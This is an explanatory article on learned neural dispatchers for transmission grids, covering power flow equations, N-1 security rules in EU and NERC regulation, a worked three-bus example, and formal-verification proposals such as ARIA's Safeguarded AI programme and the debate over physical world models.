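# AI dispatch and control of electricity grids under formally specified security constraints

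## How grid operators keep power within limits

Electricity dispatch is the choice of how much each generator, battery or flexible load produces or uses in the next interval, typically a few minutes long. The operators of transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power between regions, use optimisation software to make this choice under written security rules. Every line has a maximum load and every substation an allowed voltage range, and the grid must stay within these limits even after the sudden loss of a component. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the software in a fraction of its running time. These networks, called learned dispatchers, map grid conditions directly to a proposed dispatch. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission also funds AI tools to manage grids and support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast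 as a Grid Burden*.

Power grids seem well suited to formal guarantees about AI because their limits are numerical, equations describe their physics, and regulators have already specified which failures a grid must withstand. In principle, a mathematician can define the acceptable states and prove that a given model never proposes a dispatch outside them. The proof's practical value depends on how much of the real grid the equations cover and on how other people and devices affect the grid in the meantime.

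### Buses, voltage, frequency and reactive power

Engineers represent a grid as a graph whose nodes are buses and whose edges are lines and transformers. A bus is a point, in practice part of a substation, where lines, generators or loads connect.

On an alternating-current grid, the voltage swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times in North America. At each bus, it has a magnitude and a phase angle, which measures how far the swing at that bus is ahead of the swing at a reference bus. Active power, which does work, flows mainly from buses with leading angles to buses with lagging ones. Reactive power does no net work but largely determines voltage levels. Heavily loaded lines consume a lot of it, and it is hard to send over long distances, so operators need sources of it near the load, such as generators, switched capacitors, or the power electronics in wind, solar and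 battery plants.

Frequency measures the balance of the whole system. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the rotating mass of the generators, which slow down together. If $E$ is the energy stored in that rotation and $f_0$ the normal frequency, a sudden shortfall $\Delta P$ makes the frequency fall at an initial rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}.$$

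If the rotating machines on a 50 Hz grid store 200 gigawatt-seconds, losing a 1 GW plant makes the frequency fall at 0.125 Hz per second. Halving the stored energy $E$ doubles that rate. Inverter-based resources (solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics) add nothing to $E$ unless their owners program them to imitate it.

### The power flow equations and their linear shortcut

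The AC power flow equations link these quantities for a grid in steady state. With $V_i$ the voltage magnitude at bus $i$ and $\theta_{ij}$ the difference between the angles at buses $i$ and $j$, the net active and reactive power that enters the grid at bus $i$ is

$$P_i=\sum_j V_iV_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}),$$

$$Q_i=\sum_j V_iV_j\,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}).$$

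The constants $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ encode which lines join which buses and how easily each line conducts. Every bus has four quantities ($P$, $Q$, $V$ and $\theta$) and two equations, so the analyst fixes two quantities per bus and a computer solves for the other two by iteration. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues instead write each voltage as a real and an imaginary part. This removes the sines and cosines and makes every injection quadratic in the voltages, which suits the proof methods they use.

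A grid of one line shows how awkward these equations are. Let the line have reactance $X$ (its opposition to changes in current) and no resistance, hold the voltage at the sending end at 1 in scaled units, and put a load at the far end that draws active power $P$ and no reactive power. The equations reduce to

$$PX = V\sqrt{1-V^2}.$$

For $PX=0.4$, two voltages satisfy this equation, 0.894 and 0.447, and grids run at the higher one. The right-hand side peaks at 0.5, when $V$ is about 0.71. If $PX$ exceeds 0.5, the equation has no solution because the line cannot deliver that much power, and trying to draw it causes voltage collapse.

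The DC approximation drops most of this. (Its name comes from a likeness to direct-current circuit equations; the grid in question still runs on alternating current.) It holds every voltage magnitude at 1, ignores resistance and therefore losses, leaves out reactive power, and replaces the sine of an angle by the angle itself. The flow on a line is then

$$f_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{X_{ij}}.$$

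Replacing the sine with the angle itself introduces little error, about half a per cent at 10 degrees and just under 5 per cent at 30. Holding the voltage constant introduces more. In the one-line grid, the approximation gives a solution for any load, so it misses both the limit of 0.5 and the drop in voltage as the load approaches it. Operators and researchers accept this because the equations are linear, and linear problems can be solved quickly even at very large sizes.

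### Four kinds of limit

Thermal limits cap the current in a line or transformer. Current heats the conductor, and a hot line stretches and sags towards whatever is beneath it. Heating takes minutes, so most equipment has a higher rating for short periods. North American rules use the term "emergency ratings", and the European Union's system operation guideline, Commission Regulation 2017/1485, uses "transitory admissible overloads".

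Voltage must stay within a band, because excessive voltage can damage equipment and motors and generators trip when voltage is too low. The band varies by place. For example, a special clause in the EU guideline lets Spain's transmission system operator (TSO, the company that runs the high-voltage grid) require plants on 300 to 400 kV lines to stay connected indefinitely at 1.05 to 1.0875 times the nominal voltage.

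Frequency limits take into account both the size of a deviation and how long it lasts. Under the same guideline, a grid moves from its normal range into an "alert state" when the deviation exceeds half of the permitted steady-state maximum for longer than a set time. A larger deviation counts as an emergency.

Stability limits concern the seconds after a disturbance, before the grid reaches a new steady state. In that time generators can fall out of step with one another, voltages can fail to recover, and frequency can rise or fall uncontrollably. Steady-state equations do not describe these changes, so engineers simulate them, and do much of that work well ahead of time. The EU guideline requires each TSO to assess dynamic stability at least once a year. Only if stability limits are close to the steady-state limits, or bind before them, must the TSO repeat the study day-ahead or, in the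 tightest case, at every stage of planning. The North American rules also allow limits that engineers have worked out offline. Dispatch software usually receives the result as a cap on the power across a group of lines.

In North America, the term "system operating limits" covers all these categories. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a briefing by one of the regional bodies that enforce the continent's reliability standards, gives the definition in effect since April 2024. The term means all facility ratings, system voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to monitor the grid before and after a contingency. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, transformer, generator or other component.

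### Who acts, and how fast

Protection acts first, without any human or dispatch software. Relays at each end of a line measure current and voltage and open the circuit breakers when a reading crosses a setting, typically within a tenth of a second of a short circuit. The EU guideline makes each TSO responsible for settings that give "reliable, fast and selective fault clearing". Where a slow response could destabilise a wide area, the breakers must clear the fault in less than the critical time calculated in the TSO's stability study.

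Over the next seconds, plants contracted to provide frequency containment reserve automatically raise or lower their output as the frequency moves. This frequency response stops the fall but leaves the frequency off its target. Restoration reserve then brings it back over the following minutes, and replacement reserve frees the restoration reserve for the next event.

On a timescale of minutes, operators or their software change the output of particular plants to match demand (balancing) or to relieve an overloaded line (redispatch). Many North American markets recompute the dispatch every five minutes. Learned dispatchers are mostly designed for this timescale, and they take the actions of the faster automatic controls as given.

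A day or so ahead, operators decide which plants will run, a step called unit commitment. A large steam plant takes hours to start and has a minimum output once running, so the decision involves on-off choices as well as output levels. A dispatcher working minutes ahead can only choose among the plants already committed.

### Optimal power flow with and without security

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest dispatch that respects the power flow equations and the limits. In its full AC form it reads: choose generator outputs $g$ and voltages $V,\theta$ to

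$$\min\ \sum_i c_i\,g_i$$

subject to the AC power flow equations at every bus, upper and lower limits on the active and reactive output of each generator, a voltage band at each bus and a current limit on each line. Here $c_i$ is the cost per megawatt-hour at generator $i$.

With the DC approximation it becomes a linear programme. Let $g$ and $d$ list generation and demand at every bus, so that $g-d$ is the vector of net injections, and let $\bar f$ hold the line ratings:

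$$\min_g\ c^{\mathsf T}g \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}(g-d)=0,\quad \underline g\le g\le\overline g,\quad -\bar f\le H(g-d)\le\bar f.$$

Each entry of the matrix $H$ is the number of megawatts that appear on one line for each megawatt injected at one bus.

Security-constrained OPF imposes the limits after each listed contingency too. When a line drops out, the power takes other paths, so every contingency $c$ in the list $\mathcal C$ has its own matrix $H^c$. The extra constraints are

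$$-\bar f^{\,c}\le H^{c}(g-d)\le \bar f^{\,c}\qquad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C.$$

*Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) uses this form for a single time period. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026), which concerns neural networks under hard linear constraints, uses an equivalent version written in terms of voltage angles. In both, the same dispatch $g$ must work for the intact grid and every damaged one, so neither formulation includes any response to the loss of a component.

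### A three-bus example

In a simple three-bus network, a line connects each pair of buses, and all three lines have the same reactance. Bus 3 has a load of 180 MW. Generator 1, at bus 1, costs £20 per MWh, and generator 2, at bus 2, costs £50 per MWh. Line 1-2 can carry 100 MW, and the other two lines can carry 200 MW each. Each generator could supply the whole load, and the contingency list includes only the losses of single lines.

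Power from bus 1 has two routes to bus 3, one direct and one through bus 2 with twice the reactance. The DC approximation splits it in inverse proportion, two thirds on the direct line and one third on the detour. Power from bus 2 divides in the mirror image. Hence, with all lines in service,

$$f_{12}=\tfrac13(g_1-g_2),\qquad f_{13}=\tfrac13(2g_1+g_2),\qquad f_{23}=\tfrac13(g_1+2g_2).$$

Ordinary OPF schedules all the power from generator 1, at a cost of £3,600 an hour. The flows are 60, 120 and 60 MW, well within the limits.

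If line 1-3 fails, all of generator 1's output must leave through line 1-2, which would carry 180 MW against a limit of 100 MW. The grid can survive that loss only if $g_1\le 100$. If line 2-3 fails instead, generator 2's output flows through line 1-2 in the other direction, so $g_2\le100$. Since the two outputs must add up to 180 MW, this means $g_1\ge 80$. Losing line 1-2 adds no further restriction. The secure range for generator 1 is therefore 80 to 100 MW. The cheapest point in it is 100 MW from generator 1 and 80 MW from generator 2, which costs £2,000 plus £4,000, or £6,000 an hour.

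| Line out of service | Flows on 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 (MW) when generator 1 supplies 180 | Flows on 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 (MW) when generator 1 supplies 100 and generator 2 supplies 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 120, 60 | 7, 93, 87 |
| 1-2 | out, 180, 0 | out, 100, 80 |
| 1-3 | 180 (over the limit), out, 180 | 100, out, 180 |
| 2-3 | 0, 180, out | 80, 180, out |

Security adds £2,400 an hour here, raising the original bill by two thirds, and the operator pays this even when nothing breaks. The extra cost comes from the limit on line 1-2. The line is nearly idle in normal operation, carrying about 7 MW, but raising its rating by one megawatt would save £30 an hour. Someone watching only the live flows would see no reason to run the expensive generator.

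### Preventive and corrective security

The £6,000 dispatch is preventively secure, meaning that after any listed loss the grid is within its limits without anybody acting. Corrective security counts on action after the loss. The optimisation then has a second dispatch $g^c$ for each contingency, with a limit $\Delta^c$ on how far generators can move in the time available, and a short-term rating $\hat f^{\,c}$ that covers the interval before they have moved:

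$$|H^c(g-d)|\le\hat f^{\,c},\qquad |g^c-g|\le\Delta^c,\qquad |H^c(g^c-d)|\le\bar f^{\,c},\qquad \mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}(g^c-d)=0.$$

Research on dispatch with corrective rescheduling dates back four decades. Pereira, Monticelli and Pinto published on it in 1985, and Monticelli, Pereira and Granville published on the corresponding optimal power flow (OPF) problem in 1987. *Solving realistic security-constrained optimal power flow problems* (Petra and Aravena, 2021) cites both papers.

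Suppose line 1-2 can carry 150 MW for fifteen minutes, and that in that time generator 2 can add 50 MW while generator 1 cuts its output by the same amount. The operator can then run generator 1 at 150 MW and generator 2 at 30 MW, for £4,500 an hour. If line 1-3 fails, line 1-2 carries 150 MW until the generators have moved to 100 MW and 80 MW. The saving of £1,500 an hour depends on generator 2 being available, the instruction getting through, and the change being completed within fifteen minutes. Unlike preventive dispatch, this approach makes the security guarantee depend on an automated controller acting correctly after the line fails.

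### What the N-1 criterion requires by law

The N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component on a defined list. The EU guideline applies this rule to every transmission system operator (TSO). After a contingency, the elements still in operation within the TSO's control area must be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". This wording dates from 2017, and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, has since recommended a revision, the *Amended SO Regulation* (2025).

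Each TSO draws up its own contingency list, and the guideline sorts contingencies into ordinary, exceptional and out-of-range. An ordinary contingency is the loss of one branch or injection, such as a line or a generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. The TSO must list it when weather or operating conditions make it significantly more likely, or when its impact on the TSO's own grid or a neighbouring one would be high. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or a loss of generation larger than the one the operators sized their reserves for.

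European law allows corrective security. The guideline defines the normal state as one in which the grid would be within limits after any listed contingency, "taking into account the effect of the available remedial actions". After the loss, the current on each line must stay within its temporary overload rating, and the TSO must have actions prepared that fit in the time the rating allows. The TSO must also consider the risk that a remedial action fails. In the three-bus grid, the £4,500 dispatch would meet these rules, but the £3,600 dispatch would not, because the cheaper dispatch puts 180 MW on a line with a short-term rating of 150 MW.

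A TSO need not comply with the N-1 rule during switching sequences, during the time it needs to prepare and activate remedial actions, or (unless its member state decides otherwise) where the consequences would stay local within its own area. After an actual loss, it must restore the normal state as soon as possible, and N-1 is then assessed from the damaged grid. The three-bus grid could not satisfy N-1 after losing line 1-3, because line 2-3 would be the load's only connection and no dispatch could make its loss harmless.

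In North America, the rules come from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards are mandatory once the US federal energy regulator, FERC, approves them. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in effect since April 2024, lists the single contingencies that every regional coordinator must consider: loss, with or without a short circuit, of a generator, a transmission circuit, a transformer, a shunt device (a capacitor or reactor that supports voltage) or one pole of a high-voltage direct-current link. Before any loss, flows must be within normal ratings, though operators may use an emergency rating if they could bring the flow back down in the time it permits. After a single loss, flows must be within the applicable emergency rating, voltages must be within emergency limits, and there must be no instability or cascading failure.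 Planned manual disconnection of customers is acceptable only after all other adjustments have been exhausted. For any multiple contingencies that a coordinator chooses to add, the methodology requires only that the grid avoid instability, cascading failure and uncontrolled separation.

Planners follow a separate standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. Its single-contingency category covers much the same components and tests most of them with a three-phase short circuit. No generating unit may fall out of step with the grid. The standard permits redispatch if operators can complete it within the time the equipment ratings allow. With footnoted exceptions, it forbids cutting off customers whom the fault did not disconnect.

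Grid operators in the EU must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, simulating each event on the contingency list against the current state of the grid. NERC's *Transmission Operations* sets the interval at 30 minutes and requires the operator to start a mitigation plan when an assessment reveals a breach. A dispatch that changes every five minutes can therefore change several times between two mandatory checks. The North American assessment also depends partly on judgement. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes it as a human evaluation of the output of two programs. The first is a state estimator, which infers the condition of the grid from imperfect measurements, and the second is a contingency analysis that starts from that estimate, so a bad estimate undermines both the analysis and the evaluation.

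Both rulebooks also cover the loss of a generator, which the three-bus example left out. If generator 1 trips while supplying 100 MW, generator 2 has to increase its output from 80 MW to 180 MW. The lines can carry the resulting flows of 120 MW on line 2-3 and 60 MW on each of the others, but generator 2 can replace the lost power only if it holds 100 MW in reserve and can release it fast enough to stop the drop in frequency.

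### Why the computation is hard at real scale

*Computationally Efficient Solutions for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2020) identifies two bottlenecks: the power flow equations are non-convex, and each contingency adds constraints that link the grid's operation after a failure to its normal dispatch.

Non-convexity means that a blend of two valid states need not be valid. Even the one-line grid is non-convex. The voltages 0.894 and 0.447 both deliver $PX=0.4$, but the voltage halfway between them delivers nearly 0.5. Most fast optimisation methods rely on such blends being valid. When they are not, a solver can settle on a dispatch that is cheaper than similar ones but not the cheapest overall, and it may have difficulty finding any feasible point.

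The second bottleneck is the number of constraints. A grid with 10,000 lines, tested for the loss of each one, has about 100 million post-loss flows to keep within limits, even in a linear model of a single time period. *Topology-based Approximations for N-1 Contingency Constraints in Power Transmission Networks* (2022) describes the usual workaround. The solver starts with few or no outage constraints, simulates the outages for the dispatch it finds, adds the constraints that the dispatch violated, and repeats until the dispatch passes. On the three-bus grid, the procedure first returns 180 MW from generator 1, finds that losing line 1-3 would cause an overload, adds $g_1\le100$, and finishes on the second attempt. Two of the eighteen upper and lower line limits in that problem define the secure range. Real grids are similar, and screening methods like the one in *Fast Security-Constrained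 Optimal Power Flow* try to discard the redundant limits beforehand. The limits that matter depend on the weather and the load, so the search has to start again when conditions change.

The AC version is harder still. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2022) surveys a public competition on this problem run by ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research. Contestants had to write one program to set the dispatch before any contingency and a second to compute the corrective response to each.

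Learned dispatchers do the slow computation in advance. Researchers solve the optimisation offline for many load patterns and train a neural network on the solutions. The network can then turn a new load pattern into generator settings with a small amount of arithmetic. Giraud and colleagues write that such a model can assess thousands of operating points in the time one conventional optimisation takes. This speed becomes more useful as grids add wind and solar, because operators who do not know the output an hour ahead would like to examine many possible levels, and a solver that needs minutes for each can examine only a few. Giraud and colleagues tested grids with between 57 and 793 buses, while models of continental grids have tens of thousands.

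In the three-bus grid, the cheapest secure dispatch for a load of $d$ megawatts, up to 200, is $g_1=\min(d,100)$, with generator 2 supplying the rest. This rule is linear on either side of a corner at 100 MW, and a model trained on it comes close but does not match it exactly. Suppose the model returns 101 MW for generator 1 at a load of 150 MW. Line 1-2 then carries about 17 MW, a sixth of its rating, and every meter on the grid gives a normal reading. The error causes an overload only if line 1-3 fails.

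## What a formal guarantee about a grid controller must state

A tester who never simulates the loss of line 1-3 at a load near 150 MW will miss the 101 MW error. A proof would have to cover every combination of load and listed failure, and anyone attempting one must first decide exactly what it should establish. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme for such guarantees, meant for AI systems of any kind.

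### World model, specification and verifier

The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which of the modeled effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides evidence that the system meets the specification, ideally a proof that others can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker evidence where a full proof is out of reach. A verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to that bound with more computing time. They also want the specification to encode levels of risk that society has accepted, preferably after collective deliberation. They want the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification, and to deliberately overestimate those effects where feasible.

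Some useful properties concern only the inputs and outputs of a neural network, such as the requirement that a small change in load produce only a small change in dispatch. A verifier can prove these without a model of the grid. However, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, explains that physical safety depends on what happens in the environment. A proof of physical safety therefore needs a model of the environment, and people have to audit that model because the proof depends on it.

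On the three-bus grid the scheme takes only a few lines. The world model is the DC approximation, together with the assumption that at most one line fails. The specification is that every remaining line stays within its rating. Let $\pi(d)$ be the output that the learned dispatcher assigns to generator 1 at a load of $d$ megawatts, with generator 2 supplying the rest. Some algebra reduces the specification to

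$$\max(0,\,d-100)\ \le\ \pi(d)\ \le\ \min(d,\,100),$$

and the verifier has to establish this for every $d$ in the input domain, the set of conditions that the proof covers.

The model that returns 101 MW at a load of 150 MW fails, and a verifier would report that load as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by hand. Engineers could then retrain the model to aim for 98 MW instead of 100. If a verifier proves that the new model stays within 2 MW of its target at every load between 120 and 196 MW, its output lies between 96 and 100 MW and meets the specification at all of those loads. The margin costs about £60 an hour, because generator 2 supplies two more megawatts at £30 per megawatt-hour above generator 1's price.

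### The guarantee as a conditional

Written out in full, the guarantee begins with an "if". For a physics model $M$, an input domain $D$ and a contingency list $\mathcal C$, it reads

$$(M\text{ describes the grid})\ \wedge\ (d\in D)\ \wedge\ (c\in\mathcal C)\ \Longrightarrow\ |H^{c}(\pi(d)-d)|\le\bar f^{\,c},$$

where $\pi(d)$ now stands for the whole dispatch. $M$ includes the line ratings, the record of which lines are in service, and the assumption that power plants follow their instructions. The verifier proves the implication. It cannot prove that the conditions on the left hold on a particular afternoon, and each of them can fail on the three-bus grid while the proof stays valid.

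At a load of 198 MW, outside the input domain, the model might still return 96 MW. Generator 2 would then supply 102 MW, and the loss of line 2-3 would overload line 1-2. If lines 1-3 and 2-3 failed together, a case not on the list, the load would lose its supply whatever the dispatch. Errors in the physics model are harder to spot. The DC approximation ignores reactive power, which also heats a line and takes up its capacity. If line 1-2 carries 100 MW of active power and 40 Mvar (megavars, the unit of reactive power) after the loss of line 1-3, its total loading is $\sqrt{100^2+40^2} \approx 108$, which is 8 per cent above its rating.

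Since the proof rules out every other route to a violation, the probability of one in a given period satisfies

$$P(\text{limit broken})\ \le\ P(M\text{ is wrong})+P(d\notin D)+P(c\notin\mathcal C).$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the dispatcher's errors. To estimate the remaining terms, engineers need records of weather, demand and equipment failures. The bound is loose, because many unlisted failures would do no harm, but it gives a rough idea of the risk. Nuclear plants often have to keep the chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year, according to *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). To claim the same figure for a grid controller from this bound alone, an engineer would have to show that wrong models, unforeseen loads and unlisted failures together occur less than once in 10,000 years.

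### Limits that become inequalities

Line ratings, voltage bands and frequency limits all translate into inequalities, provided that the world model contains the quantity in question.

| World model | Limits that engineers can state in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DC approximation | Active power on lines, active output of generators | Voltage, reactive power, losses, all changes over time |
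| AC power flow | Current on lines, voltage bands, reactive output | Frequency, the seconds after a fault |
| Simulation over time | Frequency, voltage recovery, generators staying in step | Relay settings and plant controls that nobody has entered |

A mismatch between specification and model can make a guarantee empty. Because the DC approximation fixes every voltage magnitude at 1, a verifier that uses it will certify that every dispatch keeps voltages between 0.95 and 1.05.

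Frequency rules need a model with time in it. Under the EU guideline, a grid enters the alert state when the frequency deviation $\Delta f$ exceeds a threshold $a$ for longer than a time $T$. A specification that forbids this reads

$$\min_{t\le s\le t+T}|\Delta f(s)|\le a\qquad\text{for every } t,$$

which means that in any stretch of length $T$ the deviation must come back to $a$ or below at least once. The formula is short, but the proof has to deal with much more than the dispatch. After the 1 GW loss described earlier, the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz in 1.6 seconds if nothing responds. The world model must therefore describe the automatic reserves, including how fast they act and how many are really available that day.

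### Decisions the rules leave to people

Someone has to decide which failures are credible. European operators must add a common-cause loss to their contingency list when conditions make it significantly more likely, but a formal specification needs a numerical threshold for "significantly". The list can also change within a day. If an approaching thunderstorm adds the loss of two circuits on the same towers, a proof based on the morning's list no longer covers every listed failure. The operator then needs a new proof, or an older one that already included the double loss and probably required a more expensive dispatch.

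The time limit on a permitted overload is less precise than it looks. In the corrective dispatch for the three-bus grid, line 1-2 may carry 150 MW for fifteen minutes and 100 MW after that, but the fifteen minutes depends on an engineer's assumptions about air temperature, wind and the conductor's initial temperature. A specification also needs either a probability that the remedial action fails or the cautious assumption that it always fails, which leads back to preventive security and its more expensive dispatch.

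Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, is harder to formalise. Translated literally, NERC's last-resort rule would let a controller disconnect customers only when no dispatch satisfies the limits. That could be a bad rule in a fast emergency, when disconnecting 100 MW early may prevent a much larger loss a minute later. To make that choice, a controller would need an estimate of how likely the larger loss is and an agreed way to weigh it against the smaller one.

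The North American rules also forbid instability but do not define it with an equation. Engineers decide in simulation studies how far generators may swing and how quickly voltage must recover. A verifier can prove that a learned dispatcher respects the resulting cap on power flows, but the proof depends on every assumption in those studies, including the choice of faults to simulate.

Dalrymple suggested a specification that compares outcomes with and without the AI system. In his example, the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. Doing nothing is a poor baseline on a grid, because the frequency falls if demand rises all morning while generators hold their output. The specification would have to compare the controller with the dispatch software that operators use now. A learned controller could still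 meet this specification while reproducing every blackout that the existing software would have allowed.

### The case for proofs on grids

Dalrymple published his essay on blackouts in June 2025, weeks after the power failure in Spain and Portugal and a substation fire that closed Heathrow airport for a day. He argued that operators keep wide safety margins because they have no detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. They hold fossil-fuel plants ready at part load even when renewable power is plentiful. He put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year. He thought AI could forecast demand, manage batteries and spot trouble faster than present systems, which would make some of that caution unnecessary.

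He did not think testing could justify giving AI the job. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible conditions, and passing those tests puts no bound on what happens in the rest. He gave the example of a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Fixes can also cause new faults. If engineers stop an AI system from shutting plants down at high demand, they may also block an emergency shutdown.

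Dalrymple proposed a procedure in which engineers and AI tools first turn requirements, such as a minimum voltage or duration of backup power, into equations. The AI system must then prove that its actions keep these quantities within bounds, and a separate program checks the proof before anyone deploys the system. An untrusted AI can do the difficult search for a proof because the checker can be simple enough for people to verify. After deployment, operators continuously compare data from the grid with the assumptions in the model.

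This procedure handles conflicting fixes well. Engineers would write the high-demand and emergency-shutdown rules into one specification, and a verifier could find the conditions in which no controller can obey both. The procedure is less suited to the heatwave example, because a proof covers that case only if the world model links the transformer's temperature to load and weather. An engineer who never thought of the link would leave it out of both the model and the tests. A proof has an advantage over tests when the engineer has included heat and cloud separately but has not considered them together, because the verifier examines every combination inside the input domain.

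Monitoring after deployment can catch some broken assumptions in time. Software can check whether the load is inside the input domain, and it can compare measured flows with the flows that the model predicts:

$$|f^{\text{measured}}-H(g-d)|\le\varepsilon.$$

If the model predicts 7 MW on line 1-2 and the meter reads 20 MW, the model is wrong somewhere, perhaps because it includes a line that is out of service. Other assumptions go untested until a failure happens. Readings from an intact grid reveal little about how a solar plant's controls will react to a short circuit, or whether a relay has the setting recorded in the database. Even if the model matches the readings on the intact grid, its error may exceed $\varepsilon$ on a damaged one.

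Dalrymple described a fallback for a controller that cannot justify its next step. Before each action, a verifier confirms that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous confirmation has already shown that it can recover. For minute-by-minute dispatch, the backup could be conventional security-constrained software. The argument still depends on the world model, and neither controller could act in time if a relay wrongly opened a breaker a tenth of a second after a fault.

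### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA backed this method with £59 million. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, called its intended product a gatekeeper, an AI tool that keeps another AI system within agreed limits for a given application. In his 2024 thesis, he listed balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration, along with supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. He looked for areas with settled science, good measurements, existing controllers for comparison and no extreme sensitivity to starting conditions.

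Grids fit these criteria well in normal operation but less well near voltage collapse, where a small increase in load can leave the power flow equations with no solution. He also did not assume an accurate model, since his list of energy tasks for the programme included keeping network models up to date as households add rooftop solar panels.

The search for applications began in August 2024 with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals that offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to work out what users needed and write models and specifications by hand. Its energy topics included real-time dispatch and keeping the grid's phase stable. Two to four teams would then receive full-time funding to build products in a second phase, for which the call gives a budget of £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. The stretch goal was for an operator to use the result in real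 operations by 2028. ARIA left verified software out of the call, saying that AI researchers already believed it was possible and valuable.

One of the funded teams worked on the edge of the grid, where millions of small devices could shift their demand. The University of Oxford (2025) announced this project, SAGEflex, in April. Dispatching so many devices centrally takes too much computation and communication, so researchers have turned to learned controllers. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, system operators have not adopted these controllers because the controllers lack safety guarantees. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also lists SAINTES, a University of Exeter project on AI decision support for energy systems.

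The programme changed direction before the second phase began. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without the programme. ARIA would put more effort into general tools for writing models and checking proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He still discussed grids as a target for attackers, because equipment that once communicated over dedicated wires now uses the internet.

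ARIA next reviewed the applications work and cancelled the second phase. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA states that it will not proceed with the planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access to a chatbot, but companies had made such AI widely available anyway. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, and cybersecurity is the only open call on the programme's funding page.

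Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* begins with cybersecurity, the kind of work the 2024 call had set aside, and lists energy dispatch in an appendix of possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again that year.

She writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and suggests neural certificates as an alternative. One example is a learned Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls as the system returns to its resting state. If such a function exists, the system is stable, and checking a candidate takes much less computation than finding one.

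ARIA's stated reasons for the change were that AI was moving too fast for the original plan and that cybersecurity was more urgent. It did not cite a failed attempt to prove something about a grid. But the planned route to a gatekeeper in a working control room no longer exists, so the programme is unlikely to settle whether the method works there.

### The dispute over models of the physical world

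In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he likes formal verification and wants research to pursue several approaches at once, but that many papers promise far too much. Critics who share this view point out that a proof is about symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. They add that engineers rarely know the precise starting state of a real system, and that safety depends on people and organisations as well as machines.

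Defenders reply that the model can be imprecise as long as it is sound, meaning that whatever really happens falls within the range it allows. They accept that this suits only fields with mature science and no chaotic behaviour, and they count electricity grids among those fields.

A calculation on the three-bus grid gives some support to both sides. An engineer who does not know the reactive flow on line 1-2 can assume that it never exceeds 40 Mvar. Active power on the line must then stay below $\sqrt{100^2-40^2}$, about 92 MW, after any listed failure, and so must the output of each generator. For a load of 180 MW, the cheapest dispatch is about 92 MW from generator 1 and 88 MW from generator 2. It costs £6,250 an hour, £250 more than before, and is secure for any reactive flow up to the assumed limit. If the engineer can justify only a limit of 50 Mvar, the cap falls to 87 MW per generator.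 The two generators can then supply only 173 MW together, so no dispatch that meets the 180 MW load can be proved secure. The operator would have to get better information about the reactive flow, disconnect customers or run the grid without a guarantee.

The critics' point about starting conditions is weaker for transmission grids than for most physical systems, because operators already run state estimators. The estimates get worse towards the edge of the grid, where operators may not know how much rooftop solar is producing. An interval wide enough to be sure of containing the true state there may be too wide to be useful.

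Defenders of the method concede that it fits poorly where outcomes depend on individual people's choices, unless those choices average out. Demand from millions of households averages out fairly well, but one large plant owner's decision to change output when the price moves does not, and neither does an attack on several substations at once.

A conditional guarantee still needs run-time monitoring to check whether its conditions hold. Some critics have asked why anyone with a guarantee would need monitoring, which is a fair objection to looser descriptions of the method. In his 2025 essay, Dalrymple wrote that a proof would cover "all possible operating conditions". In the next sentence he limited the claim to settings that match the mathematical model, and a verifier can support only that limited claim.

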